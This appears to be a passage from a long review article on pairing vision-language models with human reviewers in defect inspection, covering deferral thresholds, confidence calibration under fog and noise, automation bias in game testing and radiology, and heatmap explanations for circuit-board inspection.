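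The study also doesn't show how well testers would separate true flags from false ones, because no testers reviewed the flags. Even a model with low sensitivity is a gain for recordings that nobody would otherwise watch, but it would not be a good reason for testers to stop watching the recordings they check now.

### A second model as the reviewer

Lu and colleagues also tried replacing the human reviewer with another model. This judge received the keyframe and the first model's verdict and reason, then confirmed or overturned the verdict. In some versions, the prompt also included an old bug report that resembled the new case.

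| | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini alone | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 35% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, judged by GPT-4.1 mini | 47% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, judged by GPT-4o mini | 48% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, judged by GPT-5 mini | 55% | 74% |
| The same judge, with an old report whose text matches the suspected bug | 57% | 75% |
| The same judge, with an old report whose picture looks similar | 46% | 71% |

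The best version raised precision by seven points and accuracy by three, but doubled the time and cost. Giving the judge old reports chosen by image similarity made it worse, because two frames can look alike without having the same bug. GPT-5 mini was a poor detector but the best judge, so a factory shouldn't choose a reviewing model by how well it inspects on its own.

Sensitivity matters here too, because accuracy can rise without the reviewer finding any missed bugs. Under the same pooled assumption as before, clearing every false flag would raise accuracy by about five points. A gain of two or three points could therefore come entirely from dismissing flags, even if some of them were correct.

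GPT-4.1 mini gained nothing from judging its own verdicts, perhaps because it repeated its errors. Different models may also share errors. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people and four VLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to tell real photographs of things such as damaged cars and spoiled food from AI-generated copies. The models' errors were strongly correlated with one another but largely uncorrelated with people's.

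That gives a person an advantage over a second model as a reviewer, at least on this task. But the people were only 65% accurate, and no better than chance on pictures from the two best image generators. The models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 6% of the fakes from one of those generators. Spotting a fake picture is different from spotting a real fault, so the correlations on an inspection line could be higher or lower.

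### Pooling separate findings

Inspectors often look for several faults in the same item, and their reports can be more useful together than separately. Campos, Marques and Nakamura studied this in *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), using a prototype app that helps hospital staff assess children in intensive care. Four experienced inspectors, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each examined 16 screenshots for usability defects, such as unclear labels, without seeing the others' findings. Pooling their reports is an "either" rule: a defect counts as found if any of them reports it.

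| | Precision | Listed defects found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four inspectors | 92% | 57% | 0.701 |
| Gemini | 83% | 43% | 0.569 |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 41% | 0.546 |
| Gemini and GPT-4o | 82% | 70% | 0.757 |
| Inspectors and Gemini | 88% | 84% | 0.861 |
| Inspectors and GPT-4o | 87% | 72% | 0.791 |

The inspectors found 72 different defects, and Gemini added 35 that none of them had reported. Precision fell slightly, from 92% to 88%. The models' false reports often concerned things a screenshot can't show. Seven of GPT-4o's 18 false reports, for example, were claims that the app didn't respond to a user's action.

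The figures for defects found depend on how Campos and colleagues made their list of defects. They collected all the reports from the four inspectors and the two models, removed duplicates, and decided which of the remaining items were real defects, which left 127. A defect that no inspector or model reported isn't on the list, so every figure in that column is too high. The four inspectors and both models together would score 100% even if they had all missed some defects.

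The overlap between the inspectors' and the models' findings gives some idea of how many defects are missing from the list. The two models together found 89 defects, including 33 of the inspectors' 72, or 46%. If they also found 46% of all the defects in the app, there would be about 194, and 67 of them would be missing from the list. The inspectors and Gemini would then have found 55% of the defects, not 84%. This estimate assumes that the models are as good at finding defects people overlook as at finding the ones people notice. If some defects are hard for everyone to find, the true total is higher.

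The last row of the table seems to contain a mistake. GPT-4o found 52 defects, 24 of which the inspectors also found, so it must have added 28. The published figure is only 20, apparently because Gemini had already found the other eight. With all 28 included, the inspectors and GPT-4o together found 79% of the listed defects. Their F1 rises to about 0.83, which removes most of Gemini's apparent advantage as a partner.

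The study doesn't compare the models with a fifth inspector, the obvious alternative. In the order the researchers counted them, the four inspectors added 16, 12, 22 and 22 new defects, so later inspectors were not adding fewer than earlier ones. Another person might have added about 20, compared with Gemini's 35. That person would probably have needed at least half an hour, since the inspectors took between 35 and 170 minutes, while the models take seconds.

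Someone still has to sort the pooled reports. The inspectors and Gemini together submitted 184, of which 22 were false and many were duplicates. The researchers did the sorting, and none of the figures include their time.

### When to defer an item

Deferral did best in the hypothetical batch because it sent the reviewer parts on which a second look was likely to help. To decide which parts those are, let p be the chance that the model's verdict is wrong, L the cost of an error and r the cost of a review. With c and s again standing for the reviewer's correction and spoiling rates, a review is worth its cost if:

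L[pc − (1 − p)s] > r

The term pc is the chance that the reviewer fixes an error, and (1 − p)s is the chance that they create one. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (r/L + s) ÷ (c + s)

Suppose the reviewer corrects 80% of the model's wrong verdicts but reverses 5% of its right ones, and a review costs 2% as much as an error. The factory should then send an item to the reviewer if the model's verdict has more than about an 8% chance of being wrong. This threshold would fall to 2.5% if the reviewer never reversed a right verdict, but only to about 6% if reviews were free, so the reviewer's errors raise the threshold more than the cost of reviews does.

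Items that are hard for the model may also be hard for the reviewer. If the reviewer corrects only half of the wrong verdicts on deferred items, the threshold rises to about 13%. A factory should therefore measure c and s on the items it would defer.

When misses and false alarms have different costs, each kind of verdict needs its own threshold for review, as with the river-temperature warnings. Suppose a miss costs $20, a false alarm costs $1 and the same reviewer costs five cents per part. A passed part is then worth reviewing if it has more than a 0.6% chance of being faulty. A flagged part is worth reviewing only if it has more than a 58% chance of being sound, because the reviewer might clear a real fault. In the example batch, a typical flagged part is worth reviewing because 84% of flagged parts are sound, but a typical passed part is not, because it has only a 0.05% chance of being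 faulty.

Deferral predates VLMs. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should refuse to answer. Chow gave each refusal a fixed cost, so the threshold is r/L in the notation above. Later work on "selective prediction" studies the trade-off between coverage (the share of items the model decides itself) and the model's error rate on those items.

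Neither approach accounts for how good the reviewer is. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed "learning to defer", in which a model learns during training when to hand a case to a particular expert, given that expert's errors. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed a method that trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, using examples of the expert's decisions. A model trained this way can keep a case it is likely to get wrong if the expert is even more likely to get it wrong. But the factory needs records of the reviewer's decisions, and may need new ones when the reviewer changes.

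Li, Chen and Yang (2026), in *UACR*, apply deferral to factory images, but with a VLM as the reviewer. A fast detector, EfficientAD, gives each picture a score, and the system accepts the picture if the score is well below the threshold for that product. It sends every picture that scores above the threshold or just below it to the VLM, which compares the picture with three normal examples and describes any fault. The researchers use labelled pictures to decide how far below the threshold a picture must score to skip the VLM.

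| | Pictures sent to the VLM | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD alone | 0% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| With Qwen3.5-9B as reviewer | 45% | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as reviewer | 44% | 91.6% | 83.9% |

These figures are averages over four public image sets. Accuracy rose by eight to ten points, but balanced accuracy rose by only one to four. This would happen if the VLM cleared many false alarms but also some real faults, as the reviewer of flagged parts does in the hypothetical batch.

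Another system in the study used the same trained VLM but chose which pictures to send it mainly by how complicated they looked. The system sent 78% of the pictures, yet reached only 88% accuracy with the larger model. Choosing the right pictures evidently mattered more than reviewing more of them.

Li and colleagues also report that Qwen3.5-9B was only 80% accurate when it judged every picture itself. The comparison is unfair because that version had no training on the products, while the reviewing version had trained on about half of the available faulty pictures. Without a test of the trained VLM on every picture, we can't tell whether the detector adds accuracy or only saves time.

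### Confident errors

Deferral depends on p, which usually comes from the model's own confidence. In the example batch, the model had low confidence on four of the five faulty parts it passed. If its confidence had been high on all five, there would have been 9.5 misses after deferral instead of 5.9, and the reviewer would still have checked 930 parts.

One can ask a VLM to state its confidence as a number, or read the probability it assigns to its answer when generating it. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested stated confidence on ten sets of questions about images, most of them in maths or geometry. For two small versions of Qwen3-VL, stated confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 43 and 40 percentage points. The models gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 54% and 56% of the time, so deferring the least confident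 answers would be little better than deferring at random.

Calibration also varied by subject. The smaller model's confidence was off by two points on general-knowledge questions about photographs, but by 79 points on one set of maths problems. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another, such as finding scratches.

Training can narrow the gap. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) train a model to rate its confidence in what it sees separately from its confidence in its reasoning. When Yang, Han and colleagues tested models trained this way, the average gap fell to 12 and 8 points, and right answers received higher confidence than wrong ones about 77% of the time. But the trained models seemed to make little use of their reasoning when they rated it, since average confidence rose slightly when the researchers hid the reasoning.

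A model could score well on such a test by learning which types of question it tends to get wrong, without checking each answer. On an inspection line, that might work until a new product or a new kind of fault appears.

Poor pictures are an even greater problem. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) gradually added noise to the part of the picture that a question was about. Accuracy dropped sharply, but average confidence hardly changed. The test measured confidence from the probabilities of the model's words, so the problem isn't limited to confidence that a model states as a number.

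Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, ran a similar test with simulated fog. Five small VLMs had to name the object inside a red box in 1,000 photographs, choosing from four answers. With visibility just under two metres, the models did no better than guessing. Yet four of them assigned their answers an average probability of between 68% and 84%, and their stated confidence averaged between 61% and 100%. The much thinner fog in a widely used robustness test lowered accuracy by less than five points, so a model could pass that test and still be overconfident in thicker fog.

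If dust collects on a factory camera's lens or the lamp fails, the model could pass faulty parts with high confidence, and deferral would send few of them to a person. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns that confidence thresholds give false security in such conditions, because they appear to work as long as the images are clear.

Offering the model a way to decline worked better. When Fauzan and Surya added the answer "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the models chose it more often as their accuracy fell. The wording mattered for one model, which was slower to decline when the answer was a plain "I don't know". Such an answer is easy to add to an inspection prompt, but all five models were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

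The probability a model assigns to its answer is probably a better guide than its stated confidence, where the software gives access to it. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two in small VLMs that identified food in photographs with blur, glare and other defects. Stated confidence stayed almost constant as the pictures got worse, while the probability still helped to pick out wrong answers. This is consistent with the fog results, because a probability can be too high overall and still be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

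Another option is to score the evidence for an answer. *SIEVES* (2026) has the model point to the part of the picture that supports its answer and then judges how good that support is. At a given limit on errors, this let models answer up to six times as many questions on their own as they could with methods that ignore such evidence.

### Correcting the confidence scores

A factory can also adjust the model's scores without changing the model. Megahed and Chen (2026) did this in *Beyond CLIP* for five manufacturing tasks, including textiles, 3D printing and car assembly. They tested CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with text, and two newer models that receive a picture and a question but return only a probability for each possible answer. For each task, they fitted a curve that converts the model's raw score into a defect probability, usually with 17 to 25 labelled pictures of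 each class.

The adjustment improved the probabilities in 13 of 15 cases, as measured by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. But for metal pans, it lowered CLIP's accuracy from 91% to 64%. Although CLIP ranked faulty pans above sound ones almost perfectly, the fitted curve put the dividing line in the wrong place. The researchers had only ten pictures of each class and no separate set for fitting the curve.

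The adjusted probabilities also depend on the defect rate. Half of the pictures in Megahed and Chen's tests showed a defect, so the probabilities are right only for a line where half the parts are faulty. On a line with a 1% defect rate, a part with an adjusted probability of 90% would have about an 8% chance of being faulty, and one at 99% would have a 50% chance. A factory that didn't correct for this would scrap many sound parts without review because their adjusted probabilities were too high.

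A factory can use labelled items to set the deferral threshold directly instead of trusting the probabilities. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) describes such a method for checking what VLMs claim about a picture. The method tries several thresholds and picks the one that accepts the most claims while the error rate, plus an allowance for chance, stays under a chosen limit. Trying more thresholds requires a larger allowance, since one of them could look good by luck.

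This can take a lot of labelled items. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted verdicts are wrong, a factory would have to check about 300 of them and find no errors. For a limit of 0.1%, it would have to check about 3,000. In the example batch, where one in 1,882 passed parts is faulty, a sample of 3,000 passed parts would contain at least one fault about 80% of the time, and the factory would then have to check more. The guarantee also covers only new items that resemble the labelled ones, so it would no longer hold if the lamp failed.

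## How a model's advice changes testers' judgements

The result of a human review depends on how the reviewer responds to the model's verdict. Zhang and colleagues measured this by asking people to look for faults in game screenshots with and without help from GPT-4o.

### The game-testing experiment

The experiment used 800 screenshots, 200 for each of four conditions. Each of the 276 participants judged 40 of them, ten per condition. In one condition, participants had only the screenshot. In another, they also had background knowledge, which consisted of the game's design documents and explanations of possible defects. In the other two, they had GPT-4o's description of the scene and its judgement of what was wrong, either with or without the background knowledge.

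Participants had to find up to two faults in each picture and classify them by type. Each correct answer earned five points, up to ten per picture. About a tenth of the pictures had no fault, and anyone who reported one there lost all ten points.

Zhang and colleagues define accuracy as the share of available points earned. This is stricter than counting correctly rejected pictures, because a person who noticed that a wall looked wrong but chose the wrong type of fault earned nothing. False alarms lowered the score only on fault-free pictures.

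Unaided participants scored 41.3%. Those given background knowledge scored 43.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants scored 62.7% with GPT-4o's help and 64.4% with both kinds of help. GPT-4o added 29 percentage points when visibility was poor and 18 when the fault was subtle. On subtle faults, adding background knowledge to GPT-4o's help raised scores by another eight points.

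### When GPT-4o was wrong

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the pictures by the kind of mistake GPT-4o had made. The first row of the table covers pictures that GPT-4o described and judged without error.

| GPT-4o's output | Unaided | With knowledge | With AI | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error in description or judgement | 41.3% | 45.5% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Wrong description, wrong judgement | 30.6% | 27.5% | 9.8% | 18.4% |
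| Right description, wrong judgement | 37.0% | 25.5% | 51.7% | 54.6% |
| Missed a fault | 34.8% | 27.4% | 24.6% | 35.7% |
| Invented a fault | 27.3% | 21.5% | 26.3% | 21.8% |

When GPT-4o got both the scene and the fault wrong, testers who had its help scored 9.8%, about a third of what unaided testers scored. When it described the scene correctly but misjudged the fault, testers who had its help did better than unaided testers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an accurate description lets testers override a wrong judgement.

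Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o's answer was partly right, so anyone who copied it would have earned some of the points. The researchers note that this kind of error was common when a picture had more than one fault or when the fault could fit several types.

When GPT-4o missed a fault, its advice lowered people's scores by ten points, and adding background knowledge brought them back to the unaided level. When GPT-4o reported a fault that wasn't there, its advice hardly changed people's scores, and background knowledge didn't help. But even without that advice, people reported a fault in nearly three-quarters of these pictures. Many of the pictures were highly stylized, and people had good reason to expect a fault because nine in ten pictures in the experiment contained one.

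### Which results hold up

The experiment has no proper AI-only condition. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o detected defects with 97.1% accuracy "under controlled conditions", but they measured this separately and don't report its score under the rules the participants followed. The experiment therefore can't show whether people improved on the model.

The first row of the table suggests that the participants made GPT-4o's verdicts less accurate. On the pictures that GPT-4o judged correctly, copying its answer should have earned most of the points, yet people scored only 68%. On all the pictures that it misjudged, they scored 20.3%, compared with 32.2% for unaided people. If we treat these scores as shares of verdicts, the participants corrected about 20% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and replaced about 32% of its right answers with wrong ones. Reviewers with those rates would lower the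 accuracy of any model that is right more than about 39% of the time.

Each condition also used different pictures. This probably matters little for the overall averages, which cover 200 pictures per condition, but the rows for GPT-4o's errors cover far fewer. If its 97.1% accuracy held for these pictures, GPT-4o misjudged about six in each condition. The published averages imply that it described about a quarter of those six correctly, so the row for errors with correct descriptions may depend on only one or two pictures per condition.

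GPT-4o wrote part of the "background knowledge", so the knowledge wasn't independent of the model. In every row where GPT-4o erred, people given only the knowledge scored 3 to 12 points lower than unaided people. Where it made no error, they scored four points higher. The knowledge seems to have passed on some of GPT-4o's mistakes. It is therefore hard to conclude that knowledge protected people when GPT-4o missed a fault, and the recovery from 24.6% to 35.7% may well be due to chance. An experiment that supplied only the design documents would be a fairer test.

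The participants were not professional testers either. About 93% were between 18 and 30, nearly all had played games before, and they spent an average of nine seconds on each picture. They completed the conditions in a fixed order, so practice or tiredness could account for small differences, such as the 1.7-point gain from adding knowledge to GPT-4o's help.

None of this is likely to explain a gain of 21 points, so hurried amateurs probably did better with GPT-4o than without it. They would probably have gained even from a much worse model, because its help added about 27 points when it made no error and subtracted about 12 when it misjudged the fault. At those rates, the average effect would stay positive until the model misjudged about 69% of the pictures. The harm from wrong advice is probably real, since other experiments have also found it, but its size here is uncertain.

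### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting the model's verdict when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Measuring the harm the advice does also requires knowing what the person would have decided alone. On the pictures that GPT-4o both misdescribed and misjudged, people with its help lost 90% of the points and unaided people lost 69%, so the advice accounts for only about 21 percentage points of the loss. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that the traditional definition counts every accepted error as over-reliance, even when the person had already made the same mistake.

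One cause of over-reliance is the effort of checking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people will sometimes skip the check when it takes about as much work as doing the task themselves. If a model is wrong on 3% of items and each check takes nine seconds, a reviewer who never misses an error still finds only one every five minutes on average. A reviewer with a long queue may think it sensible to accept the model's verdicts unchecked, especially if someone else bears the consequences of missed errors.

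Another cause is people's belief that the system is better than they are, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) links to complacency and automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review suggests that generative models could make the bias worse because their fluent text can sound more certain than it should, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

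Under-reliance can come from reviewers' confidence in their own judgement, but it can also happen when they can't see a defect that the model correctly reports. If a reviewer looks for a reported faint crack and sees nothing, rejecting the report seems reasonable, and the reviewer can't easily tell whether the model invented the crack. Telling reviewers to trust the model less would make them accept fewer invented cracks but also reject more real ones.

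### GPT-5.1 and used-car prices

In a newer experiment that measured both kinds of error, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. All had bought or evaluated a used car before, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. Each person judged 16 listings with photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1, and had to spend at least 20 seconds on each. Three automotive experts had decided the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that GPT-5.1 was right on exactly 75% of them.

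People who saw only the model's overall verdict were right 61.8% of the time, 13 points below the model alone. They corrected 43.8% of its wrong verdicts but overturned 32.2% of its right ones, a ratio of 1.4. Because the model was right 75% of the time, they needed a ratio of 3 to match its accuracy. Three other groups saw more of the model's output, and the best of them reached 66.9%. Over the whole experiment, people rejected good advice in 20.8% of decisions and accepted bad advice in 15.3%, so under-reliance caused more of the errors.

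Half of the participants also saw two separate verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based on the photographs and the other on the specifications. These participants accepted right advice more often than the others (74.7% against 69.8%) but corrected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). The effect appeared only when the two verdicts agreed. Mishra and colleagues had set the overall verdict to be right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence of accuracy. An inspection system that displays several checks by the same model could mislead reviewers in the same way.

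Everyone in this experiment worked with AI, so it can't show whether the advice helped. Judging a price is also quite different from finding a scratch. But the time limit makes it harder to dismiss the result as carelessness, and the model's known score provides the comparison missing from the game-testing experiment.

Even in medicine, where research on AI advice is extensive, few studies have tested people working with VLMs. Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, searched the literature up to December 2025 for studies of models that diagnose from both images and patient records. Of the 18 that met their criteria, only one tested physicians using such a model as an assistant. Physicians in that study, which included a trial with 668 eye patients in China, were more accurate with the model than without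 it.

### Wrong suggestions to expert readers

Evidence on experts comes mostly from medical images and from AI that is not a VLM. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

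The radiologists assigned each X-ray a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. The last column of the table is calculated for a set in which 70% of the suggestions are right, as with the 40 X-rays.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
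| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Only the very experienced group was more accurate than the suggestions alone, and only by about one percentage point. If 90% of the suggestions had been right and the radiologists had behaved the same way, this group would have been about 79% accurate, 11 points worse than the suggestions. Choosing a neighbouring category also counted as an error, so these figures don't mean that radiologists overlooked most of the cancers.

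The large drops in the experiment are weaker evidence of over-reliance than they seem, because the radiologists never read the same X-rays without suggestions. Some of the cases with wrong suggestions may have been harder. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the missing comparison, because its nine readers judged 20 brain-scan cases both with and without a real AI system. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the results support Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience gives some protection.

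Experience seems to help less when the AI leaves a fault unmarked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader assessed 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

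A missing mark is harder for the reader to catch than a false one, because it doesn't direct them to a place they can examine. On any inspection display that draws boxes around suspected faults, a picture without a box looks like one the model has passed.

Eye-tracking showed that the readers also looked less actively. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one place) a second with AI and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%. By the random-search formula, 6% fewer fixations would lower detection only from 71% to about 69%. Unless the readers also spent far less time on each case, most of the loss must have come from cancers that they looked at but dismissed.

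On the 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, the readers did better with AI, correctly passing 39% instead of 21%. The tool showed every mark that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy X-ray on which the tool placed three marks, scoring 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious without AI, and only two did with it.

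The readers may also have become less willing to report anything by the second session, which would explain why they caught fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. This is hard to rule out because Taib and colleagues always ran the unaided session first.

### Judging first and seeing the model's verdict second

A common remedy for over-reliance is to have people record their own judgement before they see the model's. Pesapane, a breast radiologist, recommends this to trainees in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calling it the cheapest protection available. It is meant to prevent anchoring, which is staying too close to the first answer one has seen, but people can also anchor on their own answer.

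Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible problems was present. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own decisions first, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their decisions. The AI was an older type of image classifier.

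| | AI alone | AI shown at once | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Problems caught | 82% | 84% | 83% |
| False alarms, as a share of absent problems | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88% | 88% | 87% |

The order made little difference to overall accuracy, and neither group improved on the AI. Accuracy is a weak measure here, because answering "absent" every time would have scored 93%.

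The radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's verdict hardly used it. They changed 70 of their 10,560 decisions and kept their own answer in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. In practice, this was close to manual inspection. The clinicians that Campagner and colleagues studied also answered first, and often kept a wrong answer despite correct advice.

Radiologists who saw the AI's verdicts at once paid more attention to the AI than those who judged first, sometimes for poor reasons. The screen showed a red triangle beside any problem the AI scored at 60% or higher. Radiologists who saw the verdicts at once reported 48% of the problems that scored just above this line and 20% of those just below it. Those who judged first reported 40% and 25%. The scores differed by only a few points, so the triangle itself appears to have influenced the radiologists. It had little effect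 on problems that needed immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully anyway.

Whether judging first helps depends on how accurate the model is. On problems where experts rarely disagree, radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who did not. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. If these differences are real, judging first improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about two-thirds of the time. That threshold is very imprecise, because the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in an experiment of this size. But reviewers who stick to their own answers are a bigger risk to a company when the model is more accurate.

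Earlier research had similar results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises studies in which people accepted wrong advice less often when they made their own judgement before seeing it. In studies with experts, judging first also made them less likely to use advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were. Another study found no difference in accuracy between judging before and after seeing the advice.

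Judging first may still be worthwhile where the model's misses are much more serious than its false alarms, since a reviewer who searches the whole part before seeing the model's verdict can't be led by it to stop early. The factory could also apply the "either" rule to the reviewer's first judgement and the model's verdict. The reviewer's reluctance to change their mind would then no longer matter, but there would be more false alarms.

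Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that judging first takes longer, which is the usual objection to it. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. On a production line, though, people who judge first could not skip the search, which is the main way a model saves labour.

People sometimes accept advice even after forming their own view. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* compared radiologists' diagnoses with and without support from DeepSeek-R1, a language model. The diagnosis changed in 128 of 500 cases, 104 times for the better and 24 times for the worse, which raised accuracy from 77% to 93%. The model worked from written findings and never saw the scans, so it helped with diagnosis, not with finding abnormalities.

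### Feedback and alternative answers

Reviewers might rely on a model more sensibly if they knew how often it was wrong. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received a language model's advice on a series of questions and learned the right answer after each one. Within a few rounds, they had adjusted their reliance on the model to match its accuracy, but they didn't seem to get better at telling which pieces of advice were true. Such feedback would help a reviewer decide how far to trust a model in general, but not whether to believe its verdict on a particular part.

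Inspectors rarely get such feedback. If a reviewer passes a faulty part because the model passed it, the customer may discover the fault months later, and the complaint may never reach the reviewer. To provide feedback, a factory would have to include some parts whose condition it already knows and tell the reviewer whether they judged those parts correctly.

Another approach is to show people more than one answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on written questions for which GPT-5 mini had low confidence. Participants saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model got right, where people improved by 17 points. They improved by only five points on questions it got wrong, which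 could be due to chance. The method reduced under-reliance on the model but did not clearly help people catch its errors.

In that study, even a perfect remedy could have helped on only a small share of questions. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the full set, and choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. On an inspection line, the two most likely answers to "Is this part faulty?" are always yes and no, so showing both would add nothing. Showing both might help a reviewer who has to name the type of fault, as the game testers did.

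## Whether showing the model's reasons helps reviewers

A heatmap shows a reviewer where to look, which a list of possible answers does not. It overlays colour on the product image, bright where the AI system found something suspicious and blue elsewhere. Senoner and colleagues tested heatmaps on the Siemens workers in 2021 and on radiologists in 2024. Both experiments used older image detectors. VLMs usually give their reasons in words, and the evidence on whether written reasons help reviewers is less encouraging.

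### Heatmaps on circuit boards

The 200 pictures in the Siemens experiment showed four types of circuit board, and 28 of the boards were faulty. The AI system had trained only on pictures of faultless boards. It based the quality score on how similar each new picture was to those pictures. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a fault and that the system made mistakes, but not how many.

The final results cover 48 workers and 9,600 judgements. Twenty-two workers saw only the score, and the other 26 also saw a heatmap. The numbers of misses and false alarms below are calculated from the published rates.

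| | AI alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Misses (of 28 faulty boards) | 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| False alarms (of 172 sound boards) | 3 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| Wrong AI verdicts corrected | n/a | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Right AI verdicts kept | n/a | 93.5% | 98.6% |

Senoner and colleagues found that the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and did not slow the workers down.

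The AI judged 195 of the 200 boards correctly, an accuracy of 97.5%. Review could therefore raise accuracy only if workers were more than 39 times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to spoil a right one. Workers with only the score corrected 86.4% of wrong verdicts and spoiled 6.5% of right ones, a ratio of 13. On average, each fixed about four of the AI's five errors and added about 13 new ones, which lowered accuracy to 93.3%. Workers with the heatmap corrected 96.9% and spoiled 1.4%, a ratio of 69. They fixed nearly all five errors and added fewer than three, which raised accuracy to 98.6%.

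The heatmap helped mainly by stopping workers from overruling the AI when it was right. A supervisor who counted only the AI errors that workers caught would have missed this benefit and thought that both groups did well.

The workers with heatmaps missed two faulty boards on average, as many as the AI, but mostly different ones. They overruled nearly all of the AI's wrong verdicts, so they must have caught nearly all the faults it missed. At least 1.8 of their 2.0 misses were therefore boards the AI had correctly flagged. If the factory had rejected every board that either the AI or the worker flagged, it would have averaged fewer than 0.2 misses and between three and four false alarms. That rule would be better if a miss is at least twice as bad as a false alarm, and Senoner's team considers misses more serious.

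The correction rates are less certain than they look, because every worker judged the same five wrong verdicts, and another five might have been much harder to spot. The heatmap group's lead over the AI alone is also small, at 0.7 points of balanced accuracy, although 19 of its 26 workers beat the AI.

### Why radiologists gained less

In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Again, some saw only a score and others also saw a heatmap.

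| | AI alone | Radiologists with score | Radiologists with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays with lesions caught | 71.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| False alarms, as a share of X-rays without lesions | 7% | 32% | 23% |
| Wrong AI verdicts corrected | n/a | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Right AI verdicts kept | n/a | 72.4% | 82.1% |

The heatmap reduced false alarms but did not help radiologists catch more lesions. With the heatmap, they followed correct verdicts more often, as at Siemens, but overruled wrong ones less often. The drop in overruling is only seven points and could be due to chance.

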